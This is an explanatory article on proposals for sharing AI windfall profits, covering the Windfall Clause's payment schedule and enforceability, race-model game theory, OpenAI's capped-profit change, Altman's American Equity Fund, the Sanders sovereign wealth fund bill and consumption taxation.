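# How AI windfall profits could be shared: windfall clauses, equity funds and dividends

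## What an AI windfall is and what sharing it requires

An AI windfall is a yearly profit so large that only a transformative advance in artificial intelligence could produce it. No firm has earned one. Since about 2020, researchers, company executives and, more recently, politicians have proposed ways to share such a profit with the public. Several of them want the arrangement in place before any firm earns a windfall, while the profit is still unlikely and promising to share it costs a firm little. The proposals range from a charitable pledge in a contract to a bill that would transfer half of the stock of AI companies to public ownership.

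### The basic terms

In everyday use, a windfall is any unexpected gain, such as an oil company's extra profit in a year of high prices. The AI sense is much narrower. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defines windfall profits as extremely high annual profits. It uses an indicative threshold of 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. If GWP is about $120 trillion, one firm would have to earn about $1.2 trillion before income tax in a single year to reach the threshold. The report describes this as unlikely but not implausible.

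The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. Equity is ownership of a company, held as shares. A person with 1% of the shares owns 1% of the company and is entitled to 1% of what it pays shareholders. Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep an asset or a firm in its present use. A landowner who would let a field for $1,000 a year, but gets $5,000 because it is the only flat ground near a town, collects $4,000 of economic rent. A government could in principle take the $4,000 and the field would stay in use. A company's high profit is harder to classify, because part of it may be rent and part may be the return that persuaded investors to take a risk years earlier.

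### Why AI might concentrate income

When an AI system does work that people used to do, its owners keep the money that used to be paid as wages. The size of this shift depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that labour's share of income falls as automation spreads if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, people and machines complement each other and wages rise.

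Suppose workers start with 60% of income and the quantity of machines per worker rises tenfold. In the standard textbook model with a constant elasticity of substitution between workers and machines, an elasticity of 2 means that the ratio of labour income to capital income falls by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten), and the labour share drops from 60% to 32%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same ratio rises tenfold and the labour share climbs to 94%. Even in the first case, pay rises by about 86% because total output grows roughly three and a half times, but the owners' income grows nearly sixfold. The model assumes that machines still need people to work with them, which supports wages. If AI systems can do almost any task better and more cheaply than a person, wages lose that support, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that many people could become unemployable through no fault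 of their own.

A larger capital share widens inequality because relatively few people own much capital. In GovAI's seminar transcript *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman guessed that about half of Americans own no stock or land.

A falling labour share benefits owners of capital in general, but a windfall also requires profits to be concentrated in one firm. AI's cost structure could cause that. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and serving one more user costs comparatively little. If a model costs $10 billion to develop, a firm with 100 million customers needs $100 from each to recover that cost, while a rival with 10 million needs $1,000. The rival cannot match the larger firm's price without losing money, so the market tends towards a few suppliers or one.

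The sums involved also keep newcomers out. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has signed seven computing contracts worth a total of $630 billion, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that 70% of that sum is non-cancellable. OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments by July 2026, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Some of this capacity will serve paying customers, so not all of the spending is strictly a fixed cost, but the effect is similar when a firm must pay whether or not it uses the machines.

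O'Keefe and colleagues add a reason specific to machine learning. When a system can apply what it learns in one field to another, data from neighbouring fields becomes more valuable to the same company, so a company active in many fields has an advantage over specialists.

Further up the supply chain, Nvidia designs the processors that many AI developers use. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), which means the direct cost of its products was about 25 cents per dollar of sales. A margin that high suggests that buyers have few good alternatives. Some of it is probably rent, but it also has to cover research for the next generation of chips.

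### How competition could prevent a windfall

If a task costs a business $1,000 in wages and an AI system can do it for $10 of computing, a sole supplier could charge $900 and keep $890. If five suppliers offer much the same system, each has a reason to undercut the others, and the price falls towards $10. The customer then keeps most of the saving, though a customer that also faces competition has to pass much of it on in lower prices. The economy gains as much as it would with a sole supplier, but no AI firm makes an unusually large profit.

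At the 2022 seminar, Altman forecast that the cost of intelligence would halve every 18 months to two years. At the slower pace, it would fall by about 97% in a decade, and buyers would receive the benefit if prices fell with costs. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, replied that sectors that depend on human contact, such as healthcare and education, would probably change more slowly.

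There are signs of price competition in 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, lists aggressive price cuts among the causes of OpenAI's recent growth, in a quarter when the company lost $1.09 on an adjusted basis for every dollar of revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, reports a prediction by Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, that businesses will route more of their tasks to cheaper open-source models. This evidence is weak in one respect, because the accounts of a firm that loses money at low prices look the same whether competition prevents it from charging more or it is keeping prices low to win customers and plans to raise them once rivals give up.

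O'Keefe and colleagues have doubts about whether AI profits will be concentrated in a few firms. If machine capabilities stay hard to transfer between fields, AI might produce many monopolies, each in its own industry, rather than one giant that spans them. Learning methods that need less data, or privacy rules that restrict its use, would weaken the firms that hold most of it. They note that economists are far from agreement.

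If competition lowers prices enough to eliminate windfall profits, a scheme that depends on those profits will collect nothing, but the worker who used to earn the $1,000 will still have lost it. Cheaper goods are of limited use to someone with no income. The case for supporting displaced workers therefore can't depend on a windfall, even if one would be a convenient way to fund that support.

### Where the money is in late 2026

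The largest profits from AI currently go to a hardware supplier, while the leading developers have enormous market values but little or no profit.

| Firm | Revenue, July–September or nearest quarter | Profit or loss, same quarter | Value of the company, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | Net profit of $65.3 billion | $3.6 trillion |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion | $1.75 trillion |
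| OpenAI | $10 billion | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion | $1.25 trillion |

The profit column mixes three measures because the companies disclose different things. Anthropic's adjusted profit, which leaves out costs such as staff pay in shares, was about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%, so it made money on a measure closer to OpenAI's. The revenue figures are not exactly comparable either, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, as Dina points out. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts OpenAI's loss for all of 2025 at about $38.5 billion, based on audited accounts.

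If Nvidia earned $65.3 billion after tax in each of four quarters, its annual profit would be $261 billion, or about 0.2% of a $120 trillion world economy. The pre-tax profit that O'Keefe and colleagues would count is somewhat higher, but still far below 1%. Nvidia's profit roughly doubled over the past year. If it kept doubling every year, it would pass $1.2 trillion, or 1% of that economy, in a little over two years. This calculation is not a forecast, since Nvidia's sales depend on its customers' spending, and some of those customers are losing money.

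A pledge written for AI developers may also not cover Nvidia. O'Keefe and colleagues define a firm as one that builds or uses AI systems capable of generating windfall profits, or attempts to do so. A company that earns its money by selling chips to such firms fits that definition poorly. Anyone drafting a scheme today would have to decide whether to include suppliers.

The values in the last column are less certain than the profits. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total. The shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, valuing it at $1.75 trillion. OpenAI has no public share price. Its $1.25 trillion valuation comes from a funding round in which investors had paid in $11 billion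 and might add $9 billion, so the whole company is valued from a sale of less than 2% of it. An owner who tried to sell a large block at once would probably get less per share.

### Why this decides between profits and shares

If a government took 5% of each firm's profit for the latest quarter, it would collect about $3.3 billion from Nvidia and little or nothing from Anthropic and OpenAI. If it instead took 5% of each firm's shares once, it would hold about $180 billion of Nvidia, $88 billion of Anthropic and $63 billion of OpenAI. Shares are therefore the only substantial source for a scheme that must obtain something from AI developers in the next few years.

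Shares bring in little cash, however. Nvidia's earnings of $2.70 a share imply about 24 billion shares, so its quarterly dividend of 25 cents a share totals about $6 billion. A holder of 5% would receive about $300 million a quarter, less than a tenth of what the 5% levy on profit would raise. To turn the rest of the value into cash, the public would have to sell shares or wait for larger payouts.

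Reported profit can fall because a company has become more valuable. Anthropic recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses on record, but its operating loss was only $693 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. The notes had become more valuable because investors had come to think the company was worth more. A pledge or tax based on profit needs its own definition of profit, or a rise in the firm's value can wipe out what the firm owes.

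The two sources also carry different risks. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect. If competition shifts those profits to customers, the shares will lose most of their value, and a public fund that holds them will share the loss. A claim on profits above a high threshold pays nothing until profits pass that threshold, but the public loses nothing if they never do. Timing matters more for shares. Private investors valued OpenAI at a little over $850 billion in June 2026, making a 5% stake worth about $43 billion; by November the same percentage was worth nearly $20 billion more. Anthropic's value moved by about $260 billion within its first day of trading.

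### The three decisions

Every scheme has to settle who is bound and by what, what it collects, and whom it pays.

A firm can commit by contract to share its windfall, or a state can require it to by law. A contract can apply across borders and doesn't require legislation, but it binds only those who sign it. A law binds every firm within its jurisdiction, but it lasts only as long as the political majority that supports it.

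A scheme may collect cash from profits, company shares, or taxes on other things such as land or consumption. The industry's current state is most directly relevant to this choice.

The size of each person's share depends greatly on whether the money is divided across the world or within one country. ABC News calculates that $1 trillion divided among the 8.2 billion people on Earth would come to almost $122 each. Divided among the roughly 340 million people in the United States, it would come to about $2,900 each. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a private pledge with global aims partly because national taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that levies them.

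The main proposals answer the three questions differently. Under the Windfall Clause, firms make a binding promise to give away a share of any profits above a threshold, and a separate body called the distributor spends the money for the common good. Altman's American Equity Fund would tax large companies on their market value, payable in shares, and landowners on their land. It would pay the proceeds to American adults. Anton Korinek, the University of Virginia economist who hosted the 2022 seminar, favours taxes that rely less on wages as AI takes over work, with a basic income to replace lost earnings. The US proposals of 2026 differ on whether contributions should be compulsory. OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund would start from donated shares, a framework the Trump administration has also floated, while Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would require a 50% transfer.

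A government or a group of firms can combine these parts. Pledges, taxes and gifts of shares can all go into the same fund, which can pay residents a regular dividend whatever the source of the money. O'Keefe and colleagues support public measures alongside their own proposal, the Windfall Clause. Combining measures requires rules on which claim comes first. Because the Windfall Clause counts profits before income tax, a signatory could owe both the pledged payment and income tax on the same dollar of profit, and the drafters would have to specify whether one reduces the other.

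## Writing a pledge of future profits that holds

Under the Windfall Clause, a firm signs a contract with the distributor, which can sue if the firm doesn't pay. The contract's central term is the windfall function, a schedule of what the firm owes at each level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the version below as an illustration and expect a final one to differ. The function works like income tax brackets, except that the brackets are set as shares of gross world product (GWP), so they grow with the world economy.

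| Annual profit as a share of GWP | Marginal rate | The same bracket if GWP is $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

### What the function would collect

In the report's worked example, a signatory earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060 (in 2010 dollars), when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

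The higher rates apply only to profit above each threshold, so the firm always keeps at least half of an extra dollar. This reduces the incentive to hold profits down on purpose. A firm in the 20% bracket that spent $1 billion on an unnecessary data centre would save only $200 million in pledge payments.

The 1% bracket raises little money, but it gets the firm used to paying and lets the distributor practise on small sums. Early payments would also help persuade a court that the firm meant the contract to be binding.

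When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only firm they could find with profits above 0.1% of GWP. Profits at Apple, the most profitable technology company, were about 0.06%. Nvidia has since passed the 0.1% threshold, with income before tax of $141.5 billion for the year to 25 January 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). If GWP was about $120 trillion, a pledge on these terms would have cost Nvidia 1% of the $21.5 billion above the threshold, or $215 million.

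Nvidia's profits have more than doubled since then. With four quarters like its latest, it would earn about $315 billion before tax, assuming the 16% to 18% tax rate it expects for the year. Under the function, it would owe about $1.9 billion a year. That is more than four times what the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015, but amounts to about 24 cents for each person on Earth.

### When the trigger misses

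The function applies to each firm separately, so the amount owed depends on how the industry's profit is divided. If ten firms each earn 0.9% of GWP, each owes 1% of its profit above the first threshold, and together they owe 0.08% of GWP. A single firm with the same combined profit, 9% of GWP, would owe 1.609%, about twenty times as much. In a $120 trillion economy, the ten firms would pay $96 billion and the single firm $1.93 trillion.

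O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause covers only a narrow set of scenarios. A drafter could widen its coverage by lowering the thresholds or by basing each firm's rate on the combined profits of all signatories. The second method would collect the same total whether one firm or ten earned those profits, but each firm's bill would depend on its rivals' profits, and boards may refuse that.

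Market value is another possible base. O'Keefe and colleagues consider it especially promising because shareholders would object if managers tried to push the share price down. But a firm could owe money in a year when it made no profit, which is roughly the situation Anthropic and OpenAI are in now.

### Why a firm might sign

A firm that signs early gets the benefits at once and bears the cost, if any, decades later. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the benefits to be public goodwill, easier hiring and lower political risk. For hiring, they cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. A gap that large probably also reflects other differences between the firms, and a pledge that may never pay out is weaker evidence of responsibility than years of visible conduct.

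The political argument seems stronger. If AI made one firm enormously rich while many people lost their jobs, governments would be under pressure to tax it heavily or seize its assets. A firm that already owed the public a share would be a less attractive target, particularly to foreign governments, which have little other claim on its profits. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, offers a partial precedent. It made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

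The same reasoning implies that the firms most likely to earn a windfall have the least reason to sign, since the pledge would cost them the most. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and see it as a reason the project is urgent.

### The legal argument from expected cost

A company's directors must act in its interests, so a shareholder might sue over a promise to give away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where a large share of major American corporations are incorporated. Delaware courts usually defer to directors' business decisions, but they require charitable gifts to be reasonable in size. As a guide, they use the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, which is 10% of taxable income. A large windfall payment could exceed that limit.

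They answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signs. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for a company of Facebook's size in 2005, but the options were worth far less when the board granted them. The comparison is imperfect, because options reward someone whose work may raise the company's value, whereas the clause pays an outsider. Delaware's time limit also helps a signatory, because shareholders generally have three years to bring such a claim and later payments under the same contract do not restart that period.

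The argument depends on the expected cost being small, and O'Keefe and colleagues estimate it at $649 million. They assume that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and that it then owes $488.12 billion every year for ever. To convert future payments into present value at a 10% cost of capital, they multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method is to divide by 1.1, because a dollar invested at 10% becomes $1.10 after a year. Multiplying by 0.9 amounts to a rate of about 11.1%, and the difference compounds over 41 years. The usual method gives:

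0.01 × $488.12 billion × 11 ÷ 1.1⁴¹ ≈ $1.08 billion

The factor of 11 comes from adding up the endless series of payments. The corrected cost, $1.08 billion, is two-thirds higher than the published one. O'Keefe and colleagues compare their figure with the roughly $414 million (in 2010 dollars) given by Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015. But Gilead gave that in one year, whereas the $1.08 billion covers every future year. Spread evenly over time, it comes to about $108 million a year, so the pledge still looks affordable on their assumptions.

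Those assumptions matter much more than the discounting. The next table keeps the payment at $488.12 billion a year and changes the odds and the wait.

| Years until payments begin | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | $1.08 billion | $10.8 billion | $53.9 billion |
| 20 | $8.0 billion | $79.8 billion | $399 billion |
| 10 | $20.7 billion | $207 billion | $1,035 billion |

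A firm that saw a 10% chance of a windfall in ten years would be giving up $207 billion, more than a tenth of Anthropic's market value in November 2026. Its directors might still defend the pledge as a good bargain, but they could no longer call it cheap. The legal case was therefore easier to make in 2020 than it is for a leading developer today.

The low expected cost also helps answer the common worry that a pledge would discourage innovation. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that windfall profits make up very little of a firm's present value, so giving up part of them barely changes what it will invest now. This argument, too, weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. They also argue that a firm in the top bracket still keeps half of each extra dollar, and that some of the innovation a pledge discourages may harm other people. Neither point depends on the odds of a windfall.

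### Whether competitors would join

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use game theory to ask when competing developers would want to sign a windfall clause. They start from an earlier model of an AI race, in which each firm chooses how much to spend on safety. This spending slows a firm down, and the fastest firm wins the whole prize. The less safe the winner is, the more likely a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing. The model's enmity parameter measures how much a firm minds losing. At 0 the firm does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

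When all firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second firm divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. A pledge reduces the effective enmity because the winner keeps less, so the loser has less to fear. How far enmity falls depends on how firms feel about the causes that receive the money. Suppose they consider a donation 20% as bad as a disaster. If the winner must give away half the prize, its safety rises to 0.72. Its expected payoff also rises, from 0.40 to 0.65 of the full prize, because the lower chance of disaster outweighs the loss from giving half away.

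Bova and colleagues find that, in their standard two-firm case, both firms gain from pledging the entire windfall as long as they consider the donations no more than 40% as bad as a disaster. The range in which firms gain widens with more competitors or greater enmity, because firms then have more to gain from slowing down. Firms also rarely want to leave the pledge once they learn who is ahead.

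These results rest on the strong assumptions that there is one winner, that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. The last condition means that no firm is bound alone, but any firm can block the clause by refusing to sign. The pledges that make the race fully safe are also much larger than the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketch. In the example above, a pledge of 10% of the prize, close to what their function takes from a $5 trillion profit, would reduce the chance of disaster only from 60% to about 56%.

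The finding about leaving does not apply to a leader so far ahead that it can be fully safe and still win. Such a firm gets nothing from the clause and would be better off without it. The model also assumes that the winner pays. It can explain why firms might stay in during the race, but a firm that already has the money has different incentives, and only the contract can make it pay.

### Getting round the contract

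A signatory could try to book its profits in another company of the same group. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Keeping profits abroad, a standard way to avoid tax, would not help because those profits would count immediately. The rule is less effective against a spin-off. If a firm near the threshold split into two independent companies with the same shareholders, neither would be the other's subsidiary, and each would start again at the bottom of the schedule. To prevent this, the contract would need a term that combines the profits of successor companies.

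Selling the AI system to a firm that has not signed is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price counts as profit, so the seller owes its share of that instead. If the system is worth $9 trillion and the seller accepts less, its shareholders lose. This works when both sides know what the system is worth. John Bridge's *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law written when he was a law student, describes a sale before the value is obvious. A majority shareholder privately believes that one business unit has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder has the firm sell the unit to an outside company for shares in that company, which are then passed to the firm's own shareholders. They keep their interest in any windfall, but the pledge binds only the original firm, which no longer owns the unit.

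To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove that the unit was worth enough at the time to trigger the clause, and that both the seller and the buyer acted improperly. A court will not normally order a firm to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith.

The remaining remedy is damages. English courts value a lost chance by its probability but award nothing if they consider the chance remote speculation. A judge could easily take that view of a claim that one business unit will soon earn 1% of the world's output. Bridge concludes that breaking the contract may be cheaper than performing it. If a firm expects to owe $488 billion and thinks the distributor has a 40% chance of winning that amount in court, breach costs the firm an expected $195 billion, plus legal fees and any damage to its reputation.

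The problem is mainly timing. Bridge expects no such difficulty once the profits exist and the payment is overdue, because the sum is then definite. The promise may also be more likely to bind under American law. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that US courts have traditionally favoured promises to charity, and that even in stricter states such as New York, a distributor that set itself up in reliance on the promise should have an enforceable claim.

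Bridge suggests several repairs but doubts most of them. The parties could appoint experts to estimate the odds of a windfall, but the firm would nominate sceptics. They could agree in writing that a windfall is not remote speculation, but a court would probably strike that out as a penalty. Two of his suggestions are more promising. The distributor could give something in return, because English courts won't order performance of a pure gift. The firm could also promise a unique class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order a firm to hand over something that money cannot replace.

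O'Keefe and colleagues also use shares to answer another objection, that investors will avoid signatories and fund rivals who keep all their profits. A signatory could pay the distributor in ordinary shares and sell new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on the windfall, so that the pledge would not reduce the investors' return. The distributor would bear the cost, however, and a firm that can keep issuing shares that rank ahead of the distributor's can shrink the pledge to very little without breaking it. A share-based clause therefore needs a limit on such shares, but a tighter limit protects new investors less and gives them more reason to avoid signatories.

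A firm that earned several per cent of the world's income might be too powerful to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using courts with wide reach and having the firm promise to pay the distributor's legal fees, grant it an ownership stake, and share any AI that would give the firm an advantage in litigation. These protections depend on courts that still function and a government willing to enforce their judgments. In a shorter conference paper, O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause probably cannot by itself deal with a firm that deliberately ignores its obligations.

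### How two real promises fared

Among leading AI developers, OpenAI came closest to making a windfall pledge. In 2019 it changed from a nonprofit into a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. As O'Keefe and colleagues describe, the cap limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and profits beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. Unlike the windfall function, the cap did not depend on the size of the world economy or on one firm's share of the industry's profit.

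In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and it kept the power to appoint the company's board.

On the favourable reading, the foundation gained from the exchange. Under the cap it would have received nothing from these profits until investors had collected enormous returns, whereas it now owns about a quarter of the company and shares in profits from the first dollar. On the critical reading, it gave up most of the money it would have received if profits became extremely large, which is the case the cap was for. Suppose the caps would have allowed investors $1 trillion in total. The 26% stake is then worth more to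 the foundation if the company pays out less than about $1.35 trillion over its lifetime. If the company pays out $10 trillion, the foundation gets $2.6 trillion plus whatever the warrant adds, compared with $9 trillion under the cap.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different futures. For someone drafting a pledge, the way the terms changed is more worrying. The nonprofit that held the public's claim to the profits also controlled the company that owed them, so no independent party could insist on the original bargain. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, could object, but they let the change go ahead after obtaining commitments from OpenAI. A distributor with its own board and right to sue would have been harder to persuade to accept the change.

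Google's promise was much more modest. When it filed to go public in 2004, it said it intended to give its foundation employee time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form". The wording was loose enough that a court might have struggled to enforce it, yet O'Keefe and colleagues report that Google followed through in 2005. New investors knew about the pledge before they bought, and it cost them about 1%. Two cases can't establish a rule, but their timing fits the concern about breach. Google's promise came due within about a year, while OpenAI removed its cap after six years in which no excess profit had gone to the nonprofit.

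## Taking a public share through taxes or company stock

A government can take a share of AI wealth without a firm's consent, so a law can cover companies that would never sign a pledge. Lawmakers have to decide what to collect and how often, and estimate how much they can take before investors put their money elsewhere.

### Altman's yearly levy

In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay into it 2.5% of their market value in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. He valued US companies at about $50 trillion and private land, without buildings, at about $30 trillion. On those figures, the levy would raise $1.25 trillion in shares and $750 billion in cash annually.

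He then assumed that both values would double within ten years and that the tax itself would lower them by 15%:

($100 trillion + $60 trillion) × 0.85 × 2.5% = $3.4 trillion a year

This matches the roughly $13,500 a year he forecast for each adult, but the tax bases are too large. The $50 trillion covers all US companies, including the smaller ones he would exempt. It also includes company-owned land, which is also part of the $30 trillion.

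The 15% fall also looks too small. Suppose a company pays out 5% of its value each year and investors insist on a 5% return. Once the levy starts, they need another 2.5% to make up for the ownership they lose each year, so they will pay only two-thirds of the old price for the same payout. The same reasoning applies to land. If values fell by a third, the fund would collect about $2.7 trillion. The fall would be smaller if investors accepted lower returns, but they could buy bonds or foreign shares instead.

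### What payment in shares solves

A cash levy would be very hard for some AI developers to pay. A 2.5% levy on OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation would be about $31 billion, more than three-quarters of a year's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, and the company is losing money. Issuing new shares would cost it no cash. Altman adds that companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore, whereas everyone who owns a share wants its price to rise. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews work by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who also argue for taxes paid in equity.

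A company might still move abroad, so Altman would apply a test based on the percentage of revenue it earns in America. At the GovAI seminar, Gale considered the international problems solvable because the United States already taxes foreign corporations on their US income. If a foreign company earned 40% of its revenue in America, the fund could claim 40% of the usual levy, or 1% of the company each year. Collecting shares may be harder than collecting cash, because the company issues its shares under another country's law.

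Payment in shares removes part of the valuation problem for private companies, because a fund can receive 2.5% of the shares without a valuation of the company. A valuation is still needed to decide which companies are large enough to owe the levy and to set any payment in cash. Altman would let private companies with revenue above $1 billion postpone the levy for a limited number of years until they list on the stock market. Those that stayed private for long could pay in cash, but the amount would have to be calculated without a public market price.

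Gale liked the idea of making everybody an owner but worried that if the government taxed only companies and land, people would avoid the tax by moving money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that a yacht does not grow in value or compound, so leaving it untaxed matters less. His answer addresses the long-run concentration of wealth, but investors who sell shares to buy gold also push down the share prices on which the levy depends.

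### What the levy costs investors

A 2.5% annual levy takes half of what an investor earns each year at a 5% return, and a quarter at a 10% return. Earlier owners keep 0.975^t of the company after t years, so they lose half of it in about 27 years. The table compares this with a single transfer of 50%, as in Sanders's bill, and with the 5% gift OpenAI has discussed. The table assumes the company issues no other shares.

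| Years after the start | Owners' share under a yearly 2.5% levy | After one 50% transfer | After one 5% gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| 10 | 78% | 50% | 95% |
| 27 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 50 | 28% | 50% | 95% |

A shrinking share can still gain value. If the company grows by 5% a year, the earlier owners' holding grows by about 2.4%, so Altman wants the rate to stay well below companies' average growth. He would phase it in, reaching the full 2.5% only once the economy had grown by 50%, and would write the permitted range of rates into the Constitution.

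He considers offshoring a smaller problem than the incentive to pay shareholders instead of investing. The levy applies every year to each dollar the company keeps until it is paid out, so a company with a mediocre project would have more reason to abandon it and pay a dividend.

### Half at once

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Sanders published in June 2026, would require an AI company to issue as many new shares as it already had and give them to a public fund, leaving its existing owners with half the company. The bill applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. It would therefore cover Nvidia, which a pledge written for AI developers might miss. A company that also has other business would have 90 days to split off the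 AI part. The requirement is not phased in, so a company whose receipts rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to giving up half its ownership.

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Half the combined November value of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI is about $3.3 trillion, so more than half of the fund's estimated value would have to come from other businesses, such as other chipmakers and the AI divisions of large technology firms.

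In theory, a one-time levy does less damage to investment than a yearly one, because the owners have already built the company by the time the tax arrives. Anyone who buys shares afterwards pays a price that reflects the government's half and earns a normal return on it. But this works only if investors believe that the government won't do it again. Suppose a project costs $100 and will be worth $130. If investors see a 20% chance that the government will take half of it, its expected value is $117 and they may still build it. At a 50% chance, the expected value is $97.50, which is less than the project costs, so they won't build it.

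Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, find that an unexpected tax on existing capital is better in theory than a continuing tax on the normal return to capital. But they set it aside as impractical because a government can't credibly promise to do it only once and owners can call it expropriation.

The Sanders bill illustrates that worry. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, but the bill also requires a company to give the fund an equal number of shares whenever it later issues shares to investors or employees. This prevents companies from diluting the public's half, but it makes raising money very expensive. Suppose a company that is already half public sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. The fund receives another $10 billion of shares for nothing, at the expense of everyone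 who already held shares. The private owners therefore gain only if the data centre is worth more than twice what it cost.

A profitable company could avoid this by spending its own earnings, and others could borrow. Developers that lose money depend more on selling shares. Anthropic's November listing alone was for about $81 billion in shares.

Critics of the bill told The Center Square that it would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them offshore. The bill would treat a company that moves its legal home abroad as American if its former shareholders still own more than half of it, unless it does substantial business in the new country. This would keep companies from avoiding the bill by moving only on paper, but it would do little to stop founders from starting their next company elsewhere.

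### Which taxes to rely on as wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood ask how a government can fund itself at all when work stops being the main source of income. In their model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is:

s ÷ (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share, the fraction of income that workers receive, and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output at a labour share of 60%, 18% at a share of 20%, and less than 5% at a share of 5%.

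Korinek and Lockwood's main replacement is a tax on consumption. A 25% tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth, since each dollar buys 20% less. It takes the same proportion whether people spend now or later, so unlike a tax on investment income, it doesn't discourage saving. To replace all current US taxes, the rate would have to be about 37.5%. Gale also suggested a consumption tax at the 2022 seminar, but pointed out that it misses people who save to build a dynasty. Korinek and Lockwood concede that an unexpected rise in the tax is partly a levy on existing savings, so it has a little of the same problem as the Sanders bill.

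A tax on economic rents is better still where a government can identify them, because it changes no one's decisions. A tax on the whole return can deter investment. If investors need an 8% return to build a data centre that would earn 30%, an 80% tax leaves them with 6%, so they would not build it.

High profits are poor evidence of rent, however. If ten firms spend $10 billion each and one of them ends up with $150 billion, the winner has made 15 times its money, but investors as a group put in $100 billion to get $150 billion. A 90% tax on the winner's gain would leave investors with $24 billion. The textbook remedy is a tax on cash flow that lets firms deduct investment immediately and refunds losses at the same rate it taxes gains. At a 30% rate, the government would have to pay $3 billion to a company that spent $10 billion more than it took in, and voters may not welcome such a payment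 to a company like OpenAI.

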